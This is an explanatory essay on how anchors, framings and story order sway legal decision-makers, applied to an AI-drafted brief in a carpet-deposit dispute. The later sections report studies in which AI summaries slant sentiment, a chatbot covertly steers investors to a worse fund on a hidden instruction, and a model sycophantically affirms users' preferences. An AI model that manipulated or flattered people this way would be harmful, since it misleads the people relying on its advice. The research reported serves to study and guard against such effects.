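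Most of these exceptions don't apply to an AI's proposed award. The 600 is an amount of money, it bears directly on the question, and the brief invites the lay member to consider it. Even an absurd figure may influence the lay member. Bystranowski and colleagues found hints that the highest anchors had weaker effects, but they had few studies to go on. The metastudy varied extremity directly and found that more extreme anchors had larger effects.

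### Judges and random sentencing demands

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported the most famous courtroom experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecution demand of either three or nine months on probation, which they were told was a random number. They judged whether it was too low, too high or about right, then set a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

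To remove any doubt about where the number came from, the researchers had junior lawyers produce it themselves by throwing dice, which were loaded to give the same two demands. Afterwards, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled nine months still gave higher sentences than those who rolled three. Bystranowski and colleagues estimate the effects at d = 0.71 for the experienced group (39 participants) and 0.80 for the dice group (52 participants). Both groups were small, and the uncertainty range for the experienced group barely excludes zero.

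Partisan or ill-informed sources had similar effects. Judges gave longer sentences in a rape case when a journalist had asked them whether the sentence would be above or below three years than when the journalist had asked about one year. In another experiment, a spectator shouted either that the defendant should get five years or that he should go free. The effect of the shout may have depended on whether the experimenters first asked participants to evaluate the suggestion. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites the study as evidence that anchoring can disappear without such a question. Across the legal studies, however, the question made no reliable difference. Even so, a designer should be wary of asking the lay member whether the AI's figure is too high or too low before asking for an award.

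Attempts to check this line of research have given mixed results. In 2015 Englich and Andreas Glöckner compared relevant with irrelevant anchors. Imhoff and Nickolaus say the irrelevant anchors had no effect, while Bystranowski and colleagues calculate d = 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones, each from 44 people. With samples that small, either could be right. Englich's review also relies on a study in which numbers appeared to act as anchors even when they were flashed too briefly for people to notice. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, a page in a database of replications, lists one replication of that study, which failed. The evidence that people are influenced by numbers they can see and think about is much stronger than the evidence for random or hidden numbers.

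### How the first number shapes the reply

In a German court the defence answers the prosecution's demand with one of its own, which ought to limit the influence of the prosecution's number. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by giving legal professionals in the defence role the file of a rape case, with a prosecution demand of either 12 or 34 months, and asking what sentence they would recommend. Those who had seen 34 months recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecution. They described strategies such as asking for the lowest possible sentence or for an acquittal.

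The researchers then gave each of these recommendations, along with the prosecution demand that preceded it, to a judge or prosecutor acting as trial judge. Sentences were again higher when the prosecution had asked for 34 months. A statistical analysis suggested that the demand influenced sentences mostly by changing the defence's recommendation. Each part had only 42 participants, and that kind of analysis can't establish a cause as firmly as random assignment can. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced lawyers would be swayed so easily, but their experiment didn't test this.

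The tenant in the deposit dispute could do the same thing. A tenant who meant to offer 100 for the carpet but then learns that the AI has proposed 600 might offer 200 and think of it as a tough reply. The lay member would then see two numbers, both higher because of the AI, and might take the tenant's offer as independent evidence of what the stain was worth. If the tenant writes the letter before seeing the brief, the AI's number can't affect it.

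### Two numbers in succession

Englich concluded from this work that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first. Unpublished experiments that Englich ran with Viola Rost supported this. Judges gave lower sentences when the defence made its demand before the prosecution did, and in a shoplifting case the prosecution's number had no detectable effect if the defence had already named one month.

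Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a much larger, preregistered test. They gave 475 advanced law students the file of a manslaughter case, in which a man had hit another over the head with a bottle, and varied both the demands and their order. These are the average sentences, in months:

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
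| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both the prosecution's and the defence's demands affected sentences, regardless of which came first. Sentences rose by about 0.29 months for each extra month the prosecution demanded, and by about 0.37 months for each extra month in the defence's demand. These slopes are closely related to the anchoring index. The defence could cancel the effect of a higher prosecution demand by asking for a shorter sentence.

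The students' sentences varied more when the demands were far apart. With the prosecution first, the standard deviation was 14 months when the demands were 105 and 75 months, and 31 months when they were 153 and 27. Both pairs average 90 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the higher number and others the lower, but the same pattern would appear if every student blended the two numbers in different proportions. Either way, when the AI and the tenant are far apart, the award depends more on who is on the panel.

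The students had a printed booklet and could turn back to the first demand before deciding, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this by arguing that judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. The lay member with the brief and the letter on the desk is in the same position. So the best available evidence gives no reason to think that the AI's figure has more influence than the tenant's because it comes first. The experiment doesn't cover someone who sees the first number and commits to an amount before the second arrives.

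The wider evidence on counter-anchors, numbers that one side offers to offset the other's, is less encouraging for the side that replies. In studies with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found that the main anchor had a smaller effect with a counter-anchor present (d = 0.40) than alone (0.63). In studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (1.18) than without one (0.84). A defendant's counteroffer itself had a weak effect (0.24), though that estimate is based on only four effects. Limits on damages also seem to act as anchors, which matters for the panel because the deposit is itself a limit and the figure of 1,000 appears throughout the file.

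A counter-anchor also can't always be extreme enough to cancel the first number. Suppose the slopes from the manslaughter case applied to the deposit, which is a large assumption. Raising the AI's figure from 400 to 600 would then add about 58 to the award, and the tenant would have to lower their own figure by about 157 to cancel it. A tenant who is already offering 100 could lower it by only 100, so even asking for the whole deposit back would not cancel the increase.

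### When it is right to follow the number

A dice roll contains no information about the case, so the correct anchoring index for it is zero. The AI's 600 may be based on the photographs, the invoice and some knowledge of carpet prices, so an index above zero isn't evidence of bias.

How far a lay member should move towards the 600 depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that lay members working from the file alone typically miss the right amount by 150, that the AI typically misses it by 100, and that neither errs consistently in one direction. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend of the two estimates gives the AI a weight of

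150² / (150² + 100²) ≈ 0.69

An index of 0.30 would then mean that people were giving the AI's estimate too little weight. If the AI typically missed by 300, the best weight would be 0.20, and an index of 0.30 would mean they were giving it too much. In practice the AI's errors and the lay member's are probably correlated, since both look at the same photographs, and this shifts the best weight further towards whichever of them is more accurate.

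People seem to distinguish informative numbers from uninformative ones to some extent, since less informative anchors had smaller effects in the metastudy. But they do this far from perfectly, as Bahník's slot machine shows, and in legal studies irrelevant numbers have had nearly as much influence as relevant ones. Some of those irrelevant numbers looked like answers, such as the damages in an unrelated case or an award on a television court show. A fluent AI can produce a number that looks like an answer whether or not the number has any basis.

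The source of the AI's number also matters. Bystranowski and colleagues found that the sum a plaintiff demands is among the strongest anchors, with d = 0.82 against a control group. They cite a 1996 study by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein in which larger demands raised awards without changing how badly hurt people thought the plaintiff was, so participants apparently weren't treating the demand as information about the injury. Bystranowski and colleagues see promise in giving decision-makers the average award in similar cases, which would also act as an anchor, but a relevant one. The 600 in the AI's brief could be the average of past awards for stained carpets or the landlord's claim slightly reduced. The lay member needs to know which before deciding how much weight to give it.

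## Estimating the pull of the first framing

Finding out where the AI got its 600 doesn't remove the effect of the word "neglect" in the same brief. An anchor moves an award along a scale that the whole panel can see, whereas a framing can change what they think the dispute is about. Researchers have no single measure of framing comparable to the anchoring index, so they estimate its effect from differences in verdicts, purchases and attitudes.

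### Equivalent descriptions and selective emphasis

Two framings can describe the same outcome, with simple arithmetic converting one into the other. Suppose the landlord offers to settle by returning 400 of the 1,000, and that a tenant who refuses has a 40% chance of getting everything back and a 60% chance of getting nothing. An AI adviser could describe this as a choice between a certain gain of 400 and a 40% chance of gaining 1,000, or between a certain loss of 600 and a 60% chance of losing 1,000. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses, so more tenants should settle after reading the first description.

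Judges lean the same way. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, is the study of 167 federal magistrate judges that Dominguez Braswell cites. One of its cases was a $200,000 copyright claim with an even chance of success and trial costs of $50,000 for each side. Some judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000, and others whether the defendant should pay $140,000. Each settlement was $10,000 better for that party than the average trial result. About 40% of the judges advising the plaintiff, who stood to gain, recommended settling, compared with 25% of those advising the defendant, who stood to lose. This isn't a pure test of framing, because the two groups advised different parties.

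This kind of framing probably matters little to the deposit panel, which sets an amount and has no gamble to accept or refuse. Saying "neglect" instead of "ordinary wear" is a different kind of framing, called selective emphasis. The two terms are not mathematically equivalent, and each directs attention to different facts. Trial lawyers use selective emphasis openly. According to Cyprus Mail's *As lawyers in Trump's hush money case know well* (2024), the prosecutor told the jury that the case was about "a criminal conspiracy and fraud", while the defence described trying to influence an election as democracy.

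*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's. The reported test statistic implies only about 20 people per group, if the groups were equal in size. No group heard a neutral opening, so we also can't tell which preview had more effect.

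### How a story becomes a verdict

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model, which explains how an emphasis can end up in a verdict. (This is a different Pennington from the one who varied the order of witnesses.) In the belief-adjustment model, people keep a running total. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors instead build a summary of the evidence and judge the summary:

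1. **Build a story.** The juror arranges the evidence into a causal sequence of initiating events, goals, actions and consequences, and fills the gaps from knowledge of similar events.
2. **Learn the verdict categories.** The judge's instructions give each verdict a list of features, such as who acted, in what state of mind and in what circumstances.
3. **Match the two.** The juror looks for the category that best fits the story. This may mean deciding whether "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape", which the law requires for self-defence. If a required feature is missing, the juror should acquit.

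Jurors may build more than one story. Hastie and Pennington (1996) write in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that jurors prefer the story that explains more of the evidence and is more coherent, meaning consistent, plausible and complete. A second coherent story lowers their confidence in the first. In the Simpson murder trial, both sides could account for the bloodstains. The prosecution said the killer had left them, and the defence said the police had planted some of them.

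The brief in the deposit case offers a ready-made story in which a plant pot leaks, a ring forms and the tenant moves out without dealing with it. Nothing in the file shows that the tenant was careless, but a reader can easily assume it. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which mock jurors did something similar. Twenty students thought aloud about whether companies should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, and their explanations usually depended on inferred motives, most often corporate greed. Mock jurors also applied their own standards, such as treating cutting corners as proof of recklessness. Only one of the twenty fully considered every legal element in the judge's instructions.

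The panel's legally trained members may do better. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* describes four trial judges, too few to establish much, who also built stories but looked early on for the facts that the law made decisive.

### Evidence in story order

Jurors who reach different verdicts tell different stories, but this doesn't prove that the stories cause the verdicts. A juror could decide first and invent the story afterwards. Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy each side's story was to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. In story order, a side's evidence followed the sequence of the original events. In witness order, it followed the testimony at the trial. These are the percentages who voted to convict:

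| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same hundred sentences, and the prosecution always went first, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78% depending on whose evidence was easier to follow. When both sides used the same arrangement, about 60% convicted. This is an order effect, but it is neither primacy nor recency, because the order of the two sides never changed. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had roughly 32 people.

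An AI brief can easily reproduce the most lopsided arrangement by presenting the landlord's case as a dated sequence of events and then listing the tenant's objections as separate points.

A single tidy story may also make people overconfident. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* reports that jurors who built one story and ignored conflicting evidence chose more extreme verdicts and felt very certain. But those jurors may have been less careful people to begin with, so the result doesn't show that giving someone a single story makes them overconfident.

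A detailed story can also backfire. In an analysis they call speculative, Hastie and Pennington suggest that the Simpson prosecutors committed themselves too early to a detailed account of the police investigation, which let the defence exploit many small inconsistencies. Similarly, if the AI writes in its brief that the pot stood on the carpet for months, one dated photograph of a bare floor could discredit the whole account.

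### The length and timing of opening statements

An opening statement, like the AI's brief, tells people what the evidence means before they see it. According to *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011), Weld and Danzig found in 1940 that a plaintiff's opening increased jurors' belief in the defendant's liability, much as a witness's testimony would have. The jurors reached a decision early, and the remaining testimony mostly changed how certain they were.

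Pyszczynski and Wrightsman found in 1981 that a long opening statement by the prosecutor led to relatively strong judgments of guilt. A long defence opening helped only when the prosecutor's had been brief.

Wells and colleagues found that the defence does better when it gives its opening statement before the evidence is presented. A defence manual from the UNC School of Government gives lawyers the same advice, warning that waiting leaves jurors to view the state's evidence without any direction from the defence.

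The same manual repeats a claim that 80 to 90% of jurors decide during or just after the opening statements. This claim is poorly sourced. IMS Legal's *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* links it to a 1966 book, *The American Jury*, which compared judges' decisions with jurors' and examined changes during deliberation. One of its two authors later pointed out that the words "opening statement" appear nowhere in the book.

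*Opening Statement* cites a 1996 study in which 70% of mock jurors kept the verdict they had privately chosen after the openings. This is weaker evidence of the openings' influence than it seems. If 60% of jurors favoured conviction after the openings and 60% did at the end, and the two opinions were unrelated, 52% would still match by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). An honest opening also previews the evidence, so many jurors would have reached the same verdict without it.

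### How often AI summaries change the framing

A language model can unintentionally introduce a framing when it summarises somebody else's text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al., 2025) tested five model families. On average, the summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26% of cases and gave extra weight to its earlier parts in 10%.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the measurements. Another model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any mismatch counted as a change. To measure position, the researchers cut each source into thirds and calculated how close in meaning the summary was to each third. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if its similarity score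 was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

Most of the changes in that version were mild. Among summaries of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries, depending on the model, and in under 1% of summaries of news interviews.

Not every change is a mistake. One reviewer praised a tablet, described its faults and ended by returning it. The summary focused on the faults, so the researchers' method recorded a shift from neutral to negative. A shopper might reasonably think the summary conveyed the reviewer's conclusion accurately.

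The direction of the change also varies. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by an average of 0.23 on its sentiment scale and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. The Amazon summaries, by contrast, tended to tone down praise. A designer therefore has to check which way an AI's brief leans.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of several news articles were closer in meaning to the article the model received first. If the deposit software gives the model the landlord's letter before the tenant's, the brief could favour the landlord for that reason alone. Swapping the letters and comparing the two briefs would show whether it does.

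Telling a model to be neutral does not reliably stop it from slanting a summary. Alessa and colleagues warned Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model, in a prompt not to omit any part of a review or alter its sentiment. Its summaries changed the framing 15.2% of the time with the prompt and 14.5% without it, while the share favouring the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Summarising each third separately also raised that share, to 15.1%. Most of the models in this research were small and all are now dated, so rates may differ in current systems.

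### Whether readers follow the framing

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which Alessa and colleagues gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of more than 60%.

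The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. If only complete reversals influenced buyers, each by 32 points, the average effect across all review summaries would be about 0.5 to 1.3 points. Milder changes would presumably add something to that. Even with an average that small, summaries would still badly mislead a few people.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a much larger experiment. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues, with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries made attitudes more favourable (d = 0.25) and the harm summaries made them less favourable (d = 0.27). Harm summaries also lowered people's intentions to act and their support for related policies, by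 slightly smaller amounts. Benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either. Because the two kinds of summary contained different information, these figures combine the effect of framing with the effect of the facts presented.

Xu and colleagues also varied where the summary appeared, which comes close to testing an AI-first order effect directly. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. The difference was small (d = 0.17 for harm summaries and 0.10 for benefit summaries), and chance could explain the second figure. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The result suggests weak primacy, although some people may have skipped a summary halfway down the page.

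The AI's framing can reappear when the lay member writes up the decision. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue, and they felt in control even when they accepted its opinionated suggestions. One participant disagreed with the assistant's stance but still accepted a few suggestions, and another denied being influenced. Several acknowledged, however, that accepting suggestions could change the direction of their text.

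People may prefer the AI's wording to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A lay member who borrows the brief's phrasing for the written decision might come to see "neglect" as their own conclusion.

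### Two accurate briefs about one carpet

Suppose the carpet was nine years old when the tenant left after four years. Each of these invented briefs is accurate:

| "Alleged neglect of a carpet" | "Alleged damage beyond ordinary wear" |
|---|---|
| The tenant moved out without having the carpet cleaned. Photographs show a stain in the outline of a plant pot. The landlord paid a cleaning company. How much should the tenant contribute? | The carpet is nine years old. The move-in inventory describes it as marked. After four years of use, photographs show a round stain. Does the stain go beyond ordinary wear? |

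A panel that starts with the left-hand brief will probably ask how large the stain is, what the cleaning cost and why the tenant did nothing about it. The right-hand brief leads to different questions, such as whether the stain was already there and how long a carpet should last.

These questions can change the award. If the carpet cost 1,200 new and should last twelve years, it had three years left and was worth 300 (1,200 × 3/12). A panel that worked this out would be unlikely to award 600 for the stain, but one that began with the cleaning bill might never do the sum unless the tenant knew the carpet's age mattered and said so in the letter. The early framing could also affect how the panel reads that letter, as with the mock jurors who interpreted later evidence in favour of the side they thought was ahead.

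A check of each sentence against the file would reveal nothing wrong with either brief. Dominguez Braswell worries about this kind of hidden choice. When asked to analyse an issue, an AI tool sets the chronology, the framing and the research priorities within seconds and gives the judge a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers it far more dangerous than hallucinations when the tool's biases mix with the judge's own and nothing prompts the judge to stop and correct them.

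### A checklist for spotting the framing

A reader can examine a brief with these questions:

1. **Which facts in the file are missing?** The left-hand brief omits the carpet's age and the inventory entry.
2. **Whose verbs are active?** On the left, the tenant fails to clean and the landlord pays. On the right, nobody does anything to the carpet.
3. **Which category comes first?** A heading that contains "neglect" gives the reader a verdict to match before any evidence.
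4. **Where does the story begin?** Starting on the day the tenant moved out excludes everything that happened to the carpet before the tenancy.
5. **Do both sides get a story?** Look for one party's case told as a sequence of events and the other's broken into a list.
6. **What does the final question assume?** "How much should the tenant contribute?" assumes that the tenant owes something.

The checklist applies the story model, but none of these experiments tested the checklist itself. A lopsided answer doesn't mean the brief is wrong, since a tenant who really did neglect the carpet will look bad in any fair account. The lay member can answer most of the questions from the brief alone, but has to open the file to find the missing facts. In this case, those facts could be worth 300 to the tenant.

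## How far courtroom findings carry over to an AI speaker

In a trial, everybody knows which side each advocate is on, and an opponent answers. The AI that wrote the deposit panel's brief has no declared side, and the only reply is a letter the tenant may have written without seeing the brief. These differences could change how much the first argument persuades people and whether coming first matters. Most recent experiments with AI measure only how much its arguments persuade people.

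### How an AI differs from an advocate

The earlier models suggest these effects:

| Difference | Effect on the AI's influence | Effect of going first |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing advocate | Stronger, because nobody points out what the AI left out | Less recency, because less of what follows contradicts it |
| Apparent neutrality | Stronger, because readers discount it less | Primacy more likely, because readers use it as a guide to the evidence |
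| Fluent writing | Stronger | Primacy more likely if the text supplies a ready-made story |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Uncertain: answers can settle doubts or drift towards the user's own view | Weaker in either direction, because the AI speaks both early and late |
| Often a better record than the listener's | Stronger, partly for good reason | None |

An AI's apparent neutrality matters most when its argument is weak. In the game with hidden sticks, showing a stick that was only weak evidence counted against the contestant. Someone who thinks the AI is summarising neutrally doesn't expect it to pick its best evidence, so a weak argument from it still slightly raises their belief in the conclusion.

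In the belief-adjustment model, a more persuasive AI loses more influence by speaking first instead of last to someone who judges step by step, because the gap between the two orders is the product of the two arguments' strengths. Suppose the tenant's letter has a strength of 0.4 and better writing raises the strength of the AI's argument from 0.5 to 0.8. The member's final belief that the tenant caused the stain rises from 0.45 to 0.54 when the AI goes first and from 0.65 to 0.86 when it goes last, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.32.

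### Weight of advice

The usual measure of an adviser's influence on a number is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the lay member first writes down 300, then sees the AI's 600 and settles on 420, the weight is (420 − 300) / (600 − 300), or 0.40. A weight of 0 means the member ignored the AI, and 1 means the member adopted its figure. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A member who starts at 590 and ends at 580 has a weight of −1, though the change is trivial, and the weight is undefined for a member who starts at 600. Researchers often drop such cases or trim the results to between 0 and 1.

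The formula also needs the person's own first estimate, so most published weights come from procedures in which the person answers first. They don't measure how much the AI's figure would have influenced someone who saw it before making an estimate.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

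People give advice from AI roughly as much weight as advice from humans. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for a fictional city and revised them after seeing scripted advice. On average, they gave a weight of 0.38 to advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, 0.41 to advice labelled as coming from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice labelled as coming from a human expert. Everyone saw the labels in the same order and on different tasks, so these small differences may be due to the order or the tasks rather than the source.

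The same data give weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 when the researchers fit one weight to all the forecasts together. That method gives more influence to forecasts that began far from the advice. Suppose one lay member starts 20 away from the AI's figure and doesn't move, and another starts 300 away and moves 240 toward it. Their average weight is 0.40, but the fitted weight is about 0.80. A designer who reads that people give an AI "a weight of 0.6" needs to know how it was calculated.

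Comparisons between AI and human advisers have produced conflicting results. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students when estimating how much of a news article a human had written. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis that reports a "human superiority effect". The result probably depends a lot on who the human adviser is.

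The courtroom finding that people move furthest when new evidence contradicts a firm opinion does seem to carry over to an AI speaker. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI, and they moved furthest when it contradicted a firm opinion. Under Bayes' rule, a recommendation that multiplies the odds by 4 moves a belief of 50% to 80%, but a belief of 5% only to 17%. The belief-adjustment formula, with a strength of 0.6, also moves 50% to 80% but moves 5% to 62%. The participants' revisions were closer to the formula, although they stopped responding to a recommendation of "over 21" once their own estimate passed about 62%, which the formula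 doesn't predict.

### Pathologists with and without the AI

Professionals might resist an AI better than students do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. By then, they no longer had their own figures in front of them. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

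Rosbach and colleagues modelled the second estimate as a blend of the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure:

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The AI's help reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results look worse at the 25% mark, a threshold that matters for a later DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, an expert moved across that line to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 (7% of all aided judgments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These reversals weren't more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, averaging 28 points instead of 19.

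These weights are probably somewhat too high, because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who judges the same image twice will give two different numbers even without advice, and a second look tends to correct an extreme first guess. That correction would often bring the expert's estimate closer to a reasonably accurate AI's figure even if the expert ignored it. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been ordinary inconsistency. Still, the experts moved towards the AI's figure even when it was worse than their own, though less strongly, which is harder to explain by a second look.

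Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates may also have relied on it less, but that link was borderline.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The weight-of-advice measure assumes that the person has an estimate to start from. Often they don't know the answer, and an AI's answer may make them less willing to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a language model that got them wrong almost every time.

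In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last experiment is the closest to an AI summary at the top of a search page, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it. The share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI gave an average rating of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

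Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In some groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, this incentive raised the share of questions people declined to answer from 1% to 7% and the share they answered correctly from 7% to 14%. Under this rule, they still lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while people who never saw the AI's answers lost less than one cent.

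Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always bad, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI reliable on other questions has some reason to trust it on this one, and several leading models the researchers checked often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments show that people didn't detect an unreliable source from its answers alone. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

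If the landlord has to prove the damage, a lay member of the deposit panel who can't tell who marked the carpet should find for the tenant. A brief that moves the member from "I can't tell" to "the tenant probably did it" changes the result, even if it persuades the member only weakly.

### A chatbot against a paid adviser

To compare an AI advocate directly with a human one, both must argue for the same side of the same question. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this with a choice between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

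Which fund was better depended on how much the person invested. With 45 units per period, A leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and B leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. With 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Any rise or fall in the index multiplies both results by the same factor, so attitudes to risk can't justify choosing the worse fund.

The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. The chatbot received this as an instruction, while human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund. Without advice, 63.7% of investors picked the better fund. These are the percentages who did so after receiving advice:

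| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbot clearly had more influence than lay people with the same incentive to persuade. Its lead over professionals is much less certain, because only 200 investors met a professional and chance could explain most of that difference.

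The model's competence did little to protect investors. Among those for whom B was the better fund, 88% chose correctly without help, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. The same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally. So an investor who had found it reliable before would have had good reason to trust it, and would have been misled by an instruction they couldn't see.

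The experiment casts doubt on two of the explanations in the table of differences. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's didn't weaken its influence, as it should have if that influence came from apparent neutrality. However, the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that another participant, acting as the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell in which direction to correct. Answers to follow-up questions can't explain much either, since investors most often sent a single message, and they sent about as many messages to humans as to the chatbot.

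More persuasive arguments are still a plausible explanation for the chatbot's advantage. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, the chatbot scored higher, and these ratings accounted for much of its advantage. But the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, which may give higher ratings to its own style.

Discussing a charitable donation beforehand had no detectable effect on its size in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, some after talking to an AI, some after talking to another participant and some with no advice. They rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but chance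 could explain these differences.

The AI may have had little effect because it adapted to the person in front of it. When asked on its own how to divide the money, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while humans did so in 47%. This tendency to agree with the view a user has expressed is called sycophancy. Participants had stated a preference before the chat, so the AI had something to agree with. It also had no instruction to push a particular amount, and the question had no right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stained carpet without revealing an opinion gives it no view to agree with.

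### When following the AI is sensible

One objection applies to all these results. If the AI is usually right, a careful person should move towards its view, so agreeing with it is not evidence of anchoring. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of deposit cases and the lay member, working alone, is right in 65%. If the member can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, they do best by always following it. They will then accept all its wrong advice, which looks like extreme overreliance, but they will still make fewer mistakes than when working alone.

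The objection also suggests that the usual problem is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. In the earlier example of an AI somewhat more accurate than the lay member, the best weight on its figure was 0.69. Most of the average weights researchers have measured are between 0.3 and 0.5.

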